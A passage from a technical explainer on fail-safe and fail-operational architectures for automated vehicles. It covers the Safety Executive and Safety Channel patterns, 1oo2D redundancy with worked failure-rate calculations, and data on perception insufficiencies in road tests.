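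(e) One cause affects both channels. The original design has no response to this while the vehicle is driving, and relies on separate sensors, different algorithms and careful engineering to make such a cause unlikely. If spray covers both sets of sensors, the nominal channel may still detect the problem and slow down, but the supervisor is no longer an independent safeguard. If a common power supply fails, neither channel can drive. Drago and colleagues assume that AD-EYE performs the stored manoeuvre when channels 1 and 2b are both silent, which still requires working brakes and power for them. A faulty map that causes errors in both the planner and the monitor is more dangerous than silence, because channel 1 then produces an unsafe path, channel 2a accepts it, and the selectors do not switch.

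## How does the three-channel Safety Executive pattern work?

The supervisor of Törngren and colleagues combines a monitor and a fallback in one safety channel. The Safety Executive pattern separates them and adds a coordinator, the safety executive, which collects fault reports and directs the shutdown. The pattern comes from the embedded-systems engineer Bruce Powel Douglass, author of *Real-Time Design Patterns* (2002). Ashraf Armoush of RWTH Aachen University later worked out its costs and its effect on safety. *Design Pattern Representation for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Armoush, Salewski and Kowalewski, 2009) gives a short account, and Armoush's thesis, *Design Patterns for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2010), gives a longer one.

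### From watchdog to executive

The pattern extends an older device, the watchdog. A watchdog is a timer, often on separate hardware, that checks that signals from a channel arrive at fixed intervals or in a fixed order. If a signal comes late or out of order, the watchdog shuts the channel down or resets it.

A watchdog is cheap, but it checks little more than timing. Armoush describes how a program can get stuck in a loop that keeps sending the signal while doing no useful work. A keyed watchdog makes this less likely by requiring specific data in a set sequence, preferably data that the program generates afresh instead of reading from memory. The watchdog can also start a built-in test of the channel whenever a signal arrives. Engineers still rarely rely on a watchdog alone in safety-critical systems, because it detects too few kinds of fault.

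Another weakness is that, after the watchdog sends its signal, the failed channel may have to carry out the shutdown itself. Armoush and colleagues point out that this can fail or take too long, especially if the machine needs a complicated series of steps to become safe. The Safety Executive pattern therefore assigns the shutdown to a separate component.

### The parts, and how many channels they make

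The nominal channel, which Douglass and Armoush call the actuation channel, reads its inputs, processes them and sends commands to the actuators, such as motors or brakes. It also sends timing signals to a watchdog that runs on its own clock. The watchdog can trigger an optional integrity check, which tests all or part of the channel's internal functions. If the watchdog detects a fault, it alerts the safety executive. One executive can supervise several nominal channels, each with its own watchdog.

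Armoush and colleagues divide the executive into safety measures, safety policies and a coordinator. In a car, switching on the hazard lights and applying the parking brake would be measures. A policy combines measures into a procedure, such as moving to the shoulder and stopping, and the coordinator carries out the policy. Because the policies are separate from the coordinator, engineers can change what the car does in a tunnel without rewriting the coordinator.

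The fail-safe processing channel is the pattern's fallback and has its own inputs, processing and outputs. Armoush and colleagues make it optional because some machines are safe once the executive has switched them off in the right order. An automated car needs this channel because switching it off in the left lane of a motorway would not make it safe.

Whether the pattern has three channels depends on the definition of a channel. In slides that share the book's title, Douglass defines a channel as a large subsystem that handles data from acquisition to actuation. By that definition there are only two, because the executive does not turn sensor data into commands. In the thesis, Armoush counts three different systems or channels when estimating cost, apparently the nominal channel, the executive and the fail-safe channel, but refers to the executive "and the two channels" when giving advice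 on clocks. For a car, three is the more useful count, because the executive needs its own processor and memory like the other two, and a company has to develop and verify it separately.

### One shutdown, step by step

Suppose the nominal computer freezes at 120 km/h in the left lane. The times below are illustrative.

1. **Fault signal.** The watchdog expects a signal every 20 milliseconds and tolerates a gap of 50. When that time is up, it alerts the executive. The car has travelled less than 2 metres.

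2. **Decision.** The coordinator selects a policy. If the road has a shoulder and the brakes and steering report no faults, the policy is to move to the shoulder. In a tunnel without one, it might be to stop in the lane with the hazard lights on.

3. **Disabling the nominal output.** The executive disconnects the nominal channel from the actuators. This matters even if the computer appears dead, because it could restart halfway through the manoeuvre and send competing commands.

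4. **Activating the fail-safe channel.** The fallback takes over the steering and brakes. Armoush and colleagues have it run in parallel with the nominal channel, so it can have a current picture of the road by then. No channel steers between the disconnection and the takeover. If this gap lasts 100 milliseconds, the car covers about 3 metres with the steering at its last angle.

5. **Confirming the safe state.** Armoush and colleagues describe no explicit step for this, but a car needs one. The executive could require a wheel speed of zero and an applied parking brake within, say, 30 seconds. If the confirmation does not arrive, it could switch to a simpler policy, such as braking in the current lane.

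### When is an executive worth its cost?

A safety executive is useful when the right response to a fault depends on the road and on which parts still work, and when several components have to act in a particular order. If a single action can make a machine safe, it does not need an executive. For an electronic throttle, a monitor-actuator pair that closes the throttle is enough, and Armoush and colleagues recommend such simpler patterns for simpler systems. A car that responded to every fault by braking in its lane could also do without an executive.

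Armoush and colleagues call the pattern very expensive because a company has to develop three systems with different architectures and then install the extra hardware in every machine. They highly recommend it only for the two highest of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives. The thesis gives it an ordinary recommendation at the three highest levels and a weaker one at the lowest. Both ratings are judgments based on what the standard recommends for individual techniques, such as watchdogs and graceful degradation, not on records of machines in service.

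### The Safety Channel pattern

Luo, Khabbaz Saberi and colleagues (2017), in *An architecture pattern for safety critical automated driving applications*, adapted the design to automated driving. Their Safety Channel pattern is for vehicles at level 3 and above, and Khabbaz Saberi's thesis, *Functional Safety* (2020), describes it in more detail. Despite its name, the pattern has three channels:

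- The actuator channel is the nominal channel, with an added check on whether the data from its sensors are valid.
- The health channel replaces the executive. It contains a health monitor and controls the arbiter, which is the pattern's selector.
- The limp-home channel is the fallback. It has only the functions needed to reach a safe state and must do so before the fault can cause harm.

The main difference from Douglass's original is that the health monitor also receives the input data, so it can check whether the nominal channel's behaviour suits the situation. For example, it could detect that the truck is accelerating while the radar shows a shrinking gap ahead. In the original, the executive responds to a watchdog that checks the nominal channel's timing and internal tests.

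The health monitor also checks the limp-home channel and compares its operating mode with that of the nominal channel. Instead of triggering a takeover, it can switch the nominal channel to a reduced mode. For example, a truck that has lost its wireless link but can still measure the distance ahead might drop back and continue. In Douglass's pattern, a detected fault leads to a shutdown or a switch to the fail-safe channel, unless the integrity check can correct it.

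In Khabbaz Saberi's example, the requirement is at level D. The actuator channel can then be developed to level A and the limp-home channel to level C. The health channel stays at level D, because the limp-home channel can help only if the health monitor detects the failure and activates that channel.

The health monitor is harder to develop to level D than a simple watchdog. Khabbaz Saberi says the pattern's drawback is that the health monitor is complex to implement, and recommends the pattern only for relatively complex driving functions. Engineers can save hardware by adding a driving function as another actuator channel that shares the other two channels. But they then have to update the health monitor to cover the ways the new function can fail, and verify again that the limp-home channel can bring the vehicle to a safe state.

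### How the pattern scored

Luo and colleagues compared their pattern with six others on reliability, safety, cost, execution time and modifiability. They scored each pattern against a basic system without safety measures and based the scores on a literature study. The table gives the scores from the thesis, where a higher number is better within each column. Modifiability has four grades, and the other qualities have three.

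| Pattern | Reliability | Safety | Cost | Modifiability | Execution time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple modular redundancy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Monitor-actuator pair | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Sanity check | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Safety Executive | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Protected single channel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Three-level monitoring | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Safety Channel | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

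Triple modular redundancy runs three copies of a channel and follows the majority. A sanity check does only a rough test of whether the output is reasonable, and a protected single channel validates its data internally. Three-level monitoring, which carmakers widely use and call E-Gas, adds layers of checks close to the actuator.

The Safety Channel pattern scores higher than the Safety Executive only on safety, and by one grade. Khabbaz Saberi attributes the difference to the health channel normally detecting a larger share of failures than the original executive. This is plausible because the health monitor has more information, but no measurement supports it.

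The table's scores do not make a good case for choosing the Safety Executive pattern, because the monitor-actuator pair equals it on four qualities and is cheaper. However, the pair has no way to drive the vehicle to the shoulder, and none of the five columns measures this ability. Triple modular redundancy has the best safety score, but Douglass notes that it protects well against breakdowns and not against design errors, which all three copies share.

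The reliability scores also depend on what counts as success. The thesis gives the Safety Executive the same reliability as a basic system. Armoush calculates an improvement by counting the system as working when the fail-safe channel takes over successfully, even if the passenger is left stranded on the shoulder. Khabbaz Saberi acknowledges that the results could differ in another context and advises engineers to repeat the comparison for their own projects.

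### Truck platoons

In a platoon, trucks follow each other closely to reduce air resistance and save fuel, and they share braking and acceleration data over a wireless link. Bijlsma and Hendriks (2017) report in *A fail-operational truck platooning architecture* that the EcoTwin consortium demonstrated two trucks driving 20 metres apart on a public road. At 80 km/h, a truck covers that distance in 0.9 seconds. The driver was the backup, but shorter distances and more automation make that role hard to perform.

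Bijlsma and Hendriks therefore designed a new architecture that keeps working after any single failure. They first analysed the existing system's utilization, delays, reliability and safety, then defined several candidate architectures and selected the most suitable. Douglass's pattern has a different aim, which is to carry out a complicated shutdown in the right order. Bijlsma and Hendriks needed the system to keep working because a truck less than a second behind another has to keep braking and steering while it opens the gap. They designed the architecture for a system they call level 2+ and left the prototype to future work.

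Luo and colleagues used EcoTwin, at level 3, as the test case for the Safety Channel pattern. Each truck has one actuator channel for speed and another for steering. These share a health channel and a limp-home channel, so by a strict count each truck has four channels.

The health monitor and the limp-home function each run on their own computer. The actuator channels needed more computing power than one computer could provide, so the team put input processing and data checks on one and the remaining processing on another. They duplicated the gateway that connects the new computers to the truck's existing data bus, and gave the limp-home computer a redundant link to it in case the main network switch fails. This was difficult because the bus's designers had not planned for such redundancy.

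Luo and colleagues describe this implementation as validation of the pattern, while the thesis says the team was still working on it. The thesis chapter reports no injected faults, no measured takeover times and no drives with a failed channel. The trucks show that engineers can map the pattern onto an existing vehicle, but not how often the health monitor detects a failure or whether the limp-home channel acts in time. The same line of work later led to a design called the Distributed Safety Mechanism.

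### Is the executive a single point of failure?

Every takeover depends on the executive. If it is dead when the nominal channel fails, the watchdog's alarm has no effect and the fallback never receives control. A formula by Armoush makes it possible to calculate how much this matters. The share of the nominal channel's unsafe failures that the pattern makes safe is

S = C · R_E · R_F

where *C* is the probability that the pattern detects the failure and activates the fallback, *R_E* is the reliability of the executive and *R_F* that of the fail-safe channel. The executive's reliability multiplies the whole benefit, so if it is zero, the other parts achieve nothing.

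For illustration, let *C* be 0.9, *R_E* 0.99 and *R_F* 0.95. The next table changes one value at a time.

| Assumption | Failures made safe |
|---|---|
| Values as above | 84.6% |
| Executive reliability of only 0.5 | 42.8% |
| Executive never fails | 85.5% |
| Fail-safe channel never fails | 89.1% |
| Detection rate of 0.99 | 93.1% |

The design needs a good executive, but in this example, making a good executive perfect improves the result by less than one percentage point, while better fault detection improves it much more. The formula assumes that the watchdog almost never fails. It also leaves out the opposite error, in which a faulty executive switches off a healthy nominal channel in fast traffic.

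Designers can answer the objection in three ways, which they can combine. One is to keep the executive simple enough to verify thoroughly. Douglass's division of labour helps because the fallback handles the difficult driving, and the executive only has to choose a policy and follow it. Luo and colleagues' health monitor is less simple in exchange for better detection.

Formal proof can recover part of the loss. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Terechko, Khabbaz Saberi and colleagues, 2022) models a later design with additional low-cost driving channels and proves that the model satisfies five safety requirements. Road tests or simulations could not have checked these requirements exhaustively. Like Krook and colleagues' verification of a supervisor, the proof covers the logic but not a real monitor's ability to recognise faults.

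Another option is to install two executives, but the designer must then decide what happens when they disagree. Suppose each has a 1% chance of failing to act when necessary and, independently, a 1% chance per year of ordering a needless stop. If either can order a takeover, the chance that both fail to act drops to 0.01%, but the chance of a needless stop rises to about 2% per year. If both must agree, the figures are reversed. Two identical executives also share design errors, so the real benefit is smaller than calculated here.

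Finally, the system can enter the safe state when the executive stops signalling. Armoush gives each nominal channel a watchdog but describes none for the executive. A designer could have the executive send a live signal, as the supervisor of Törngren and colleagues does, and set the selector to switch to the fallback when the signal stops. The fallback then needs a standard manoeuvre, because the coordinator that would have selected a policy is no longer available. With this design, a failed executive causes an unplanned stop instead of remaining a hidden danger, but as with the supervisor, a partly failed executive may keep sending the signal.

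The selector poses the same problem, since the commands of both driving channels pass through it. If it sticks on the nominal channel, the fallback cannot act, and if it passes nothing on, neither channel can drive. AD-EYE uses two selectors in parallel for this reason. The brakes and the steering could also each select a channel separately, but then the brakes might act on commands from the fallback while the steering still acts on those from the nominal channel.

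### The five test failures

(a) The nominal computer goes silent. Both versions handle this failure best. When the timing signals stop, the executive disconnects the computer and the fallback moves the car to the shoulder. The watchdog must have its own clock, because a clock failure that froze the computer would otherwise freeze the watchdog too.

(b) The nominal computer sends a plausible path into an occupied lane. Douglass's original pattern misses this error if the program keeps sending its timing signals on schedule. A built-in test might find corrupted memory, but probably not a programming mistake. In the Safety Channel pattern, the health monitor can compare the channel's behaviour with the sensor data, but it detects the error only if its developers included a suitable check and the data show the neighbouring car.

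(c) The nominal channel misses a pedestrian although nothing is broken. The original pattern does not handle this case, because neither the watchdog nor the executive monitors the road. The fail-safe channel may have a sensor that detects the person, but it cannot start a takeover. With suitable sensor data, the health monitor could catch the miss, although Luo and colleagues designed their pattern to handle faults. In the EcoTwin trucks, one computer builds the world model, and a health monitor that relied on that model would miss the pedestrian too.

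(d) The safety channel fails unnoticed. Either the executive or the fallback can fail in this pattern, and Douglass's original has no watchdog on either, so designers have to add self-tests. In the Safety Channel pattern, the health monitor can detect that the limp-home channel has crashed while the nominal channel can still stop the car. However, a limp-home channel with a blind sensor may continue to report a normal operating mode. If the health monitor itself fails, the failure stays hidden unless the loss of its signal triggers a stop.

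(e) One cause affects both driving channels. Armoush requires separate processors, memories and clocks, which protects against some common causes but not against the loss of a shared power supply. Without power, the executive cannot direct a shutdown and the fallback cannot carry one out. If spray covers both sets of sensors, the executive can still run its procedure, but the fallback cannot detect the shoulder. A faulty map is harder to notice because the timing signals continue and the built-in tests pass. If another fault then causes a takeover, the fallback may use the same map and steer toward a shoulder that does not exist.

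## How does the 1-out-of-2 pattern with diagnosis work?

The 1-out-of-2 pattern with diagnosis, or 1oo2D, has two channels that can each drive the car and check themselves for faults. If one reports a fault, a selector drops it and the car continues on the other. Unlike the Safety Executive pattern, 1oo2D has no separate component that decides when the fallback takes over. The two channels are often equal computers, in which case the one in charge, called the master or primary, is the nominal channel and the backup is the safety channel.

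### The notation, and a confusion between industries

"M out of N", or MooN, describes a group of N channels in which M are enough to perform the function. A 1oo2 pair needs only one working channel, a 2oo2 pair needs both, and 2oo3 is triple redundancy with a majority vote. A D at the end stands for diagnosis. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* explains that in a single channel with diagnosis, 1oo1D, a diagnostic circuit switches the output off when it finds a fault, which turns a dangerous failure into a safe one. The circuit can also fail, so engineers have to add its failure rate to the calculation.

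The job the channels must do depends on the industry. In refineries and chemical plants, which follow IEC 61508, the safety function is usually a shutdown. A 1oo2 pair goes to the safe state if at least one channel trips, as Analog Devices' *Musings on a 1oo2 Architecture* explains. The current that keeps the plant running passes through both channels in series, so either can interrupt it. Both channels must fail dangerously before the plant loses its protection, but false shutdowns become more frequent, according to GlobalSpec. In a 2oo2 pair, the outputs are in parallel. The plant keeps running if one channel fails with its output off, but a channel that fails with its output on prevents the shutdown.

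Car engineers use 1oo2D to mean that one healthy channel is enough to keep driving. According to Automotive IQ's *The first level-3 automated vehicle is on the road*, level 3 systems are generally fail-operational and use this design. A plant engineer might call the same arrangement 2oo2D. PTQ (2024), a trade magazine for refiners, describes 2oo2D as two self-checking channels in parallel, so that if one fails, the other keeps the plant running. It warns that an undetected dangerous failure in either channel defeats the system.

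The plant version of 1oo2D is more cautious. Analog Devices describes it as a 2oo2 pair, in which both channels must demand a shutdown. The pair changes to 1oo1D once it can attribute a failure to one channel. If the channels disagree and the fault could be in either, the plant shuts down.

A car on a motorway lacks this last step. A plant engineer can resolve any doubt by shutting the plant down and losing production. In the car, silence from both driving computers is a dangerous failure, as is a wrong command. The IEC 61508 formulas for 1oo2D treat a shutdown as a safe outcome, so a carmaker cannot apply their results unchanged.

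### Four cases

When both channels are healthy, the master drives. Designs differ in what the backup does then. *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs* (Schorn, 2021), a diploma thesis at TU Wien, describes a design in which the backup calculates everything but sends nothing. The only valid states are that one computer sends or that neither does. Alternatively, both computers could send all the time, and the electronics that receive the commands would choose between them. This would simplify the computers but make the receiver more complex.

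When one channel reports a fault, it stops sending output and the other continues, leaving the car without a backup. In his conference slides *The Safe State*, Alexander Much (2015) recommends not driving like this for "long". He proposes restoring the second channel in less than ten seconds by restarting the critical function on a third computer, which drops comfort functions to make room. This works only if the software can move between computers and the third computer can reach the sensors and brakes over the network. Otherwise, the remaining channel has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition.

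When both channels report faults, neither can drive. The brakes and steering then need their own fallback, such as the stored manoeuvre in AD-EYE. Schorn assumes that only one fault occurs at a time and leaves simultaneous faults to a separate "never-give-up" strategy.

The outputs may also differ while neither channel reports a fault. Comparing them shows that something is wrong, but not which channel is at fault. A pair that relies on comparison alone is therefore only fail-safe, as Much points out, and its safe state is a complete shutdown. Elektrobit's *The safe state* instead defines one computer as the master, which the selector follows when the outputs disagree. This is the right choice if the backup is faulty, but if the master is faulty, the car follows its wrong commands even though correct ones are available.

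A car that goes to a safe state when its two channels disagree, as a plant would, needs a third, simpler way to stop. One of the two channels is wrong, and if either of them performs the minimal risk manoeuvre, it may be the wrong one.

### How Schorn's backup takes over

Schorn's design has no separate selector. Each controller contains two powerful processors, which run independently developed versions of the driving software, and a safety processor, which compares their results. If the results differ, the whole controller goes silent. This comparison shows which controller is at fault, but the two controllers together need four powerful processors. Schorn also assumes that both software versions produce exactly the same output from the same input, and leaves open how to handle small differences. Two independently written planners would rarely produce identical output.

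In each controller, the driving programs send a heartbeat, a message like the supervisor's live signal, to the safety processor every 10 milliseconds if their checks find no error. The two safety processors also exchange heartbeats. When a controller detects a fault in itself, it stops its heartbeat, and a power-management chip cuts the supply to its network transceivers so that it cannot send anything. The other controller detects the missing heartbeat and starts sending commands. The heartbeats travel over two different networks because, if there were only one and it failed, the backup would take over from a healthy primary and both would send commands.

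Schorn built a simplified prototype from two existing car computers, with one network and random numbers in place of driving commands. The backup took over after the second missing heartbeat. The calculated switching time was between 51.5 and 71.4 milliseconds, depending on when the fault occurs. When Schorn disconnected the primary's power, the recorded gap was 60 milliseconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 2 metres. The backup was already running, because starting its operating system would have taken much longer. The switch was fast in this test, but a power cut is the easiest fault to detect.

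### What self-checks find and what they miss

The pattern depends on each channel detecting its own faults. Much and Schorn describe many of the available checks, and the table shows which faults each type misses.

| Check | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lockstep processors | Two cores run the same program on the same data, and a circuit compares the results | Programming mistakes and wrong input |
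| Memory and message codes | Extra bits reveal that data have changed in storage or on the way | Data that were wrong from the start |
| Coded processing | The program stores each value as, say, a multiple of 7, so any other number reveals an error | Programming mistakes; it also costs memory and computing time |
| Watchdogs and timing checks | Signals must arrive on time and program steps must run in the right order | Wrong results that arrive on time |
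| Self-tests | The computer solves a task with a known answer | Brief faults between two tests |
| Plausibility checks | Values must lie within limits or fit other measurements | Wrong values within the limits |

None of these checks detects a functional insufficiency. If a camera system misses a pedestrian in glare, the processors' outputs still match, the memory is intact, and an empty road is a plausible result.

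Even for hardware faults, the checks are weakest where the computing load is highest. Stoffel (2025), in *On-Demand Triple Modular Redundancy for Autonomous Vehicles*, a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, notes that the usual lockstep microcontrollers are too slow for a level 4 vehicle's driving software and lack the graphics processors its neural networks run on. The chips that can run this software reach only ASIL B, two levels below the highest.

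Engineers express the quality of the checks as diagnostic coverage:

DC = λ_detected / λ_dangerous

Here *λ_dangerous* is the rate of all dangerous failures and *λ_detected* is the rate of those that the checks detect. If a computer has 100 dangerous failures in ten million hours and the checks detect 99, the coverage is 99%. In the remaining failure, the computer sends wrong commands while reporting that it is healthy.

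### Worked example: where the remaining risk comes from

Suppose each channel fails at a rate *λ* of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. If one channel fails, the other takes one minute to stop the car. The coverage is 99%, and the selector uses the master's output whenever the two outputs differ.

The pair can fail in three main ways. Both channels may fail independently within the same minute. Either can fail first, so the rate is

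2 · λ² · T = 2 × (10⁻⁵)² × 1/60 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹² per hour

The master may also fail without its checks noticing, and the selector then follows its wrong commands:

(1 − DC) · λ = 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

Finally, one cause may disable both channels. Engineers describe this with the beta factor, *β*, the share of a channel's failures that also affect the other channel. With a share of 2%, the rate is

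β · λ = 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

Stoffel reports that ISO 26262 sets a target for ASIL D of less than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour. Independent double failures are about 3,000 times rarer than this limit, but the total failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour is 30 times higher than the limit. The next table shows what would reduce the total.

| Assumption | Undetected master failures | Common causes | Total per hour |
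|---|---|---|---|
| Values as above | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Stop takes ten minutes | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Coverage of 99.9% | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Common-cause share of 0.2% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Both improvements | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Each channel fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

A slower stop makes no visible difference, because independent double failures remain negligible. Diagnostic coverage and common causes determine the result, and even a tenfold improvement in both misses the target. Only the last row, where the channels fail a hundred times less often, meets the target. ISO 26262 recommends a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL B, so in this example two ASIL B computers could together meet the ASIL D target if the assumed coverage and common-cause share hold.

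The common-cause share is the hardest of these numbers to establish, because common-cause failures are too rare to count in a test fleet. Under IEC 61508, engineers estimate it from a checklist of measures such as physical separation and different components. A reader's comment on an Analog Devices blog post gives 10% as an example of the maximum, which applies to systems without self-diagnosis. Diagnosis helps because a shared cause such as overheating may disable the channels at different times, so the first failure can serve as a warning. With a share of 10%, common-cause failures alone would occur at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a hundred times the target.

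Schorn's reliability model leads to a similar conclusion. It assumes a coverage of 90% and distinguishes permanent faults from temporary ones, after which a channel can recover. If a channel recovers within an hour on average, the pair runs for an average of about 46,000 hours before it fails. Making recovery ten times faster adds only 27 hours. With Schorn's failure rates, about nine in ten failures of the pair come directly from faults that the checks miss. Raising the coverage to 99% would extend that average to roughly 250,000 hours.

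All these figures are for random hardware failures. They exclude software mistakes and functional insufficiencies, and no one can derive their rates from chip failure rates.

### Reliable in parallel, but unable to locate a fault

*Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer, 2022) compares arrangements of up to three sensors and four computing units. It uses Markov models, which list every combination of working and failed parts and the rates at which the system moves between them. In these models, each computing unit fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, each sensor fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, and failed parts are not repaired.

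The survival probabilities below follow from their failure rate for the computing units alone, leaving out the sensors.

| Arrangement | Still working after 1,000 hours | After 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1oo2 | 99.1% | 60.0% |
| 2oo2 | 81.9% | 13.5% |
| 1oo3 | 99.9% | 74.7% |
| 2oo3 | 97.5% | 30.6% |
| 1oo4 | 99.99% | 84.0% |
| 2oo4 | 99.7% | 46.9% |

For any number of units, the parallel arrangement, in which one working unit is enough, is the most reliable. But Julitz and colleagues rule it out unless diagnosis is added, because otherwise there is no way to determine which unit is right. The 99.1% figure for 1oo2 assumes that the car always follows the healthy computer. Real self-checks cannot guarantee this, so the figure is an upper limit. The model also allows only one part to fail at a time, which excludes common-cause failures.

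A 2oo2 pair is less reliable than a single computer because losing either computer ends the function. Of the arrangements that can locate a fault by comparison, Julitz and colleagues favour 2oo4 for the computing units and recommend more research on it, but they leave open whether the gain justifies the cost of four units. They also point out that better diagnosis for parallel systems would reduce complexity and increase reliability, which is the aim of 1oo2D.

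### A third computer on demand

Stoffel takes a different approach to locating the fault. Two computers run the same program on the same data and compare results. A third computer has a copy of the program in memory but does not run it, and steps in only if the results differ. Each disagreement goes through the following steps:

1. Each computer condenses its result into a short code, a hash, and sends it to the other. If the hashes match, both computers may pass on their results.
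2. If they differ, the third computer wakes its copy of the program and works through the stored recent data until it reaches the disputed calculation.
3. The computer whose hash differs from the other two is the faulty one, and the system shuts down the program on it.
4. The third computer takes its place while the faulty one restarts. Afterwards the original pair resumes, ready for another fault.

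One backup computer could hold inactive copies of all the driving programs. For a system that needs ten computers, Stoffel counts 21 with this method and 30 with full triple redundancy.

Stoffel tested the design with a neural network that detects lane markings, first on a bench with a recorded image and then in a heavy truck. In both tests the system processed 1,000 samples and found the deliberate error in sample 200. Handling the fault took 3.2 seconds on the bench, the worst case, and 2.9 seconds in the truck. This is about fifty times as long as Schorn's switch took with the backup already running and the location of the fault clear. On the bench, the program took about two seconds to produce its first result after being woken, compared with some 90 milliseconds for a normal calculation.

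During these 3.2 seconds, a truck at 80 km/h travels 71 metres without a confirmed result. If it brakes gently from the start, the distance falls to 56 metres, which Stoffel still considers critical because the road may bend. He proposes adding a small safety processor that keeps the truck on the last confirmed path, possibly with a radar to detect braking vehicles ahead. The program could also wake faster if it reserved its memory in advance.

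The design works only for programs that do not depend on their own earlier results, which excludes many methods for tracking objects or the vehicle's position. The network switch between the computers is a single point of failure. Each test ran once, in a single truck, so the times are an early indication and not a reliable worst case. Stoffel justifies using two ASIL B computers by decomposition, but together they would still have to meet the hardware target for ASIL D.

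### Identical channels or a nominal and safety pair?

Two identical channels offer better availability than a nominal channel with a simple safety channel. Either can drive at full capability, so the failure of one does not force the car into a crude emergency manoeuvre. The channels are also easy to compare, because any difference between them on the same input indicates a fault.

However, identical copies share every design mistake. Schorn's two controllers use the same operating system and basic software for cost reasons, and the thesis has to assume that these contain no faults. Schorn considers this the assumption least likely to hold in practice. Stoffel also concedes that three identical computers are vulnerable to systematic faults and suggests using three different chips.

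A pair of nominal and safety channels, such as the supervisor of Törngren and colleagues, is less likely to have the same mistake in both channels. But the two channels normally produce different paths, so comparing their outputs reveals little. The monitor has to determine whether the nominal path is safe, which is harder than checking whether two hashes match.

Schorn also examines a compromise that pairs a self-checking primary computer with a simpler limp-home computer. The limp-home computer sends commands all the time, but the actuator electronics use them only when the primary's commands stop arriving. This design saves the cost of a second full computer and allows more diversity. However, it still depends on the primary detecting its own faults, because nothing outside the primary's path checks it.

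### The five test failures

(a) The nominal computer goes silent. This is the failure that 1oo2D handles best. The heartbeats stop, and in Schorn's prototype the backup was sending after 60 milliseconds. With two equal channels, the backup has the full set of driving functions and can choose a suitable place to stop. Stoffel's design would have to treat the missing result as a disagreement, or the healthy computer would wait for it indefinitely.

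(b) The nominal computer outputs a plausible path that leads into an occupied lane. If the backup runs the same program, it calculates the same path, the outputs match and the car changes lanes. Stoffel's third computer stays inactive, and would only confirm the wrong path if it were activated. If the two channels ran different software, their outputs would differ, but a selector that favours the nominal computer would still follow the dangerous path. Schorn's full design could prevent this, because the two independently written programs inside the primary channel would produce different results, which would shut that channel off.

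(c) The nominal channel misses a pedestrian although nothing is broken. If both channels are identical and use the same kind of sensors, both miss the pedestrian, and every diagnosis reports a healthy system. A backup with different sensors or software might detect the pedestrian. The selector then receives contradictory outputs from two healthy channels, and if its rule favours the master, it discards the backup's warning.

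(d) The safety channel fails unnoticed. If the backup crashes, the master detects the missing heartbeat and can stop the car. A backup that keeps sending heartbeats but would produce wrong commands is harder to detect, especially in Schorn's design, where its output is not used until a takeover. In the worked example, such hidden failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If no further test reveals them over 5,000 hours of driving, the backup is defective for an average of 0.025% of that time. The master then fails without a working backup at a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, a quarter of the ASIL D target. A design that constantly compares the two outputs would detect the fault the first time they differed.

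(e) One cause affects both channels. Schorn gives each controller its own battery and avoids connecting both batteries to both controllers, because an overvoltage in one battery could then destroy both controllers. Separate batteries do not protect against a fault in the shared operating system, which could stop both computers at once and leave the vehicle with only a stored manoeuvre. Spray on both sets of sensors may trigger a plausibility check, but a faulty map produces the same wrong path in both channels, so they agree and the path appears correct.

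## What happens when the channels perceive the road differently?

Suppose an automated car is driving at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian walking in its lane. The sun is low and the nominal channel's cameras miss the pedestrian, but the safety channel's radar detects them. On another day the lane is empty, but the safety channel reports a ghost object, a pedestrian who isn't there. In both cases the monitor receives the same data, with the safety channel reporting a pedestrian and the nominal channel reporting a free lane. The car should brake for the real pedestrian and drive on past the ghost, but the monitor can't distinguish the two cases from this data.

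Self-checks don't help here, because nothing is broken on either day. To catch a perception error, the monitor would need accurate information about what is on the road. *The Safety Shell* points out that a human driver supplies this information, at least approximately, on test drives. Without a driver, the best available substitute is a second channel that perceives the road in a different way, since an identical one would miss the pedestrian too.

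### How common are insufficiencies?

For years, companies testing automated cars in California had to report every disengagement, when automated driving ends and the test driver takes over. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, sorted more than 2,500 reports from 2021 by cause. Functional insufficiencies were about five times as common as faults. *The Safety Shell*, which shares several authors with that study, puts the shares at 69% for functional insufficiencies and 14% for faults.

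These figures describe only the test cars of 2021. They are approximate because some companies described events in more detail than others. Fu and colleagues counted a fault only if the report clearly stated one, so they may have counted some unreported faults as insufficiencies.

Fu and colleagues also watched 32 videos of road tests, totalling just over ten hours, and compared the road with what the cars' displays showed. They found 71 situations in which the system made an error, such as missing a traffic light. In 62 of them, a collision or another hazard could have followed if the driver had not stepped in or if other road users had behaved differently. Errors in the world model and in the planned motion were the most common in both the videos and the official reports. Some of the videos came from the companies, which may have picked favourable drives.

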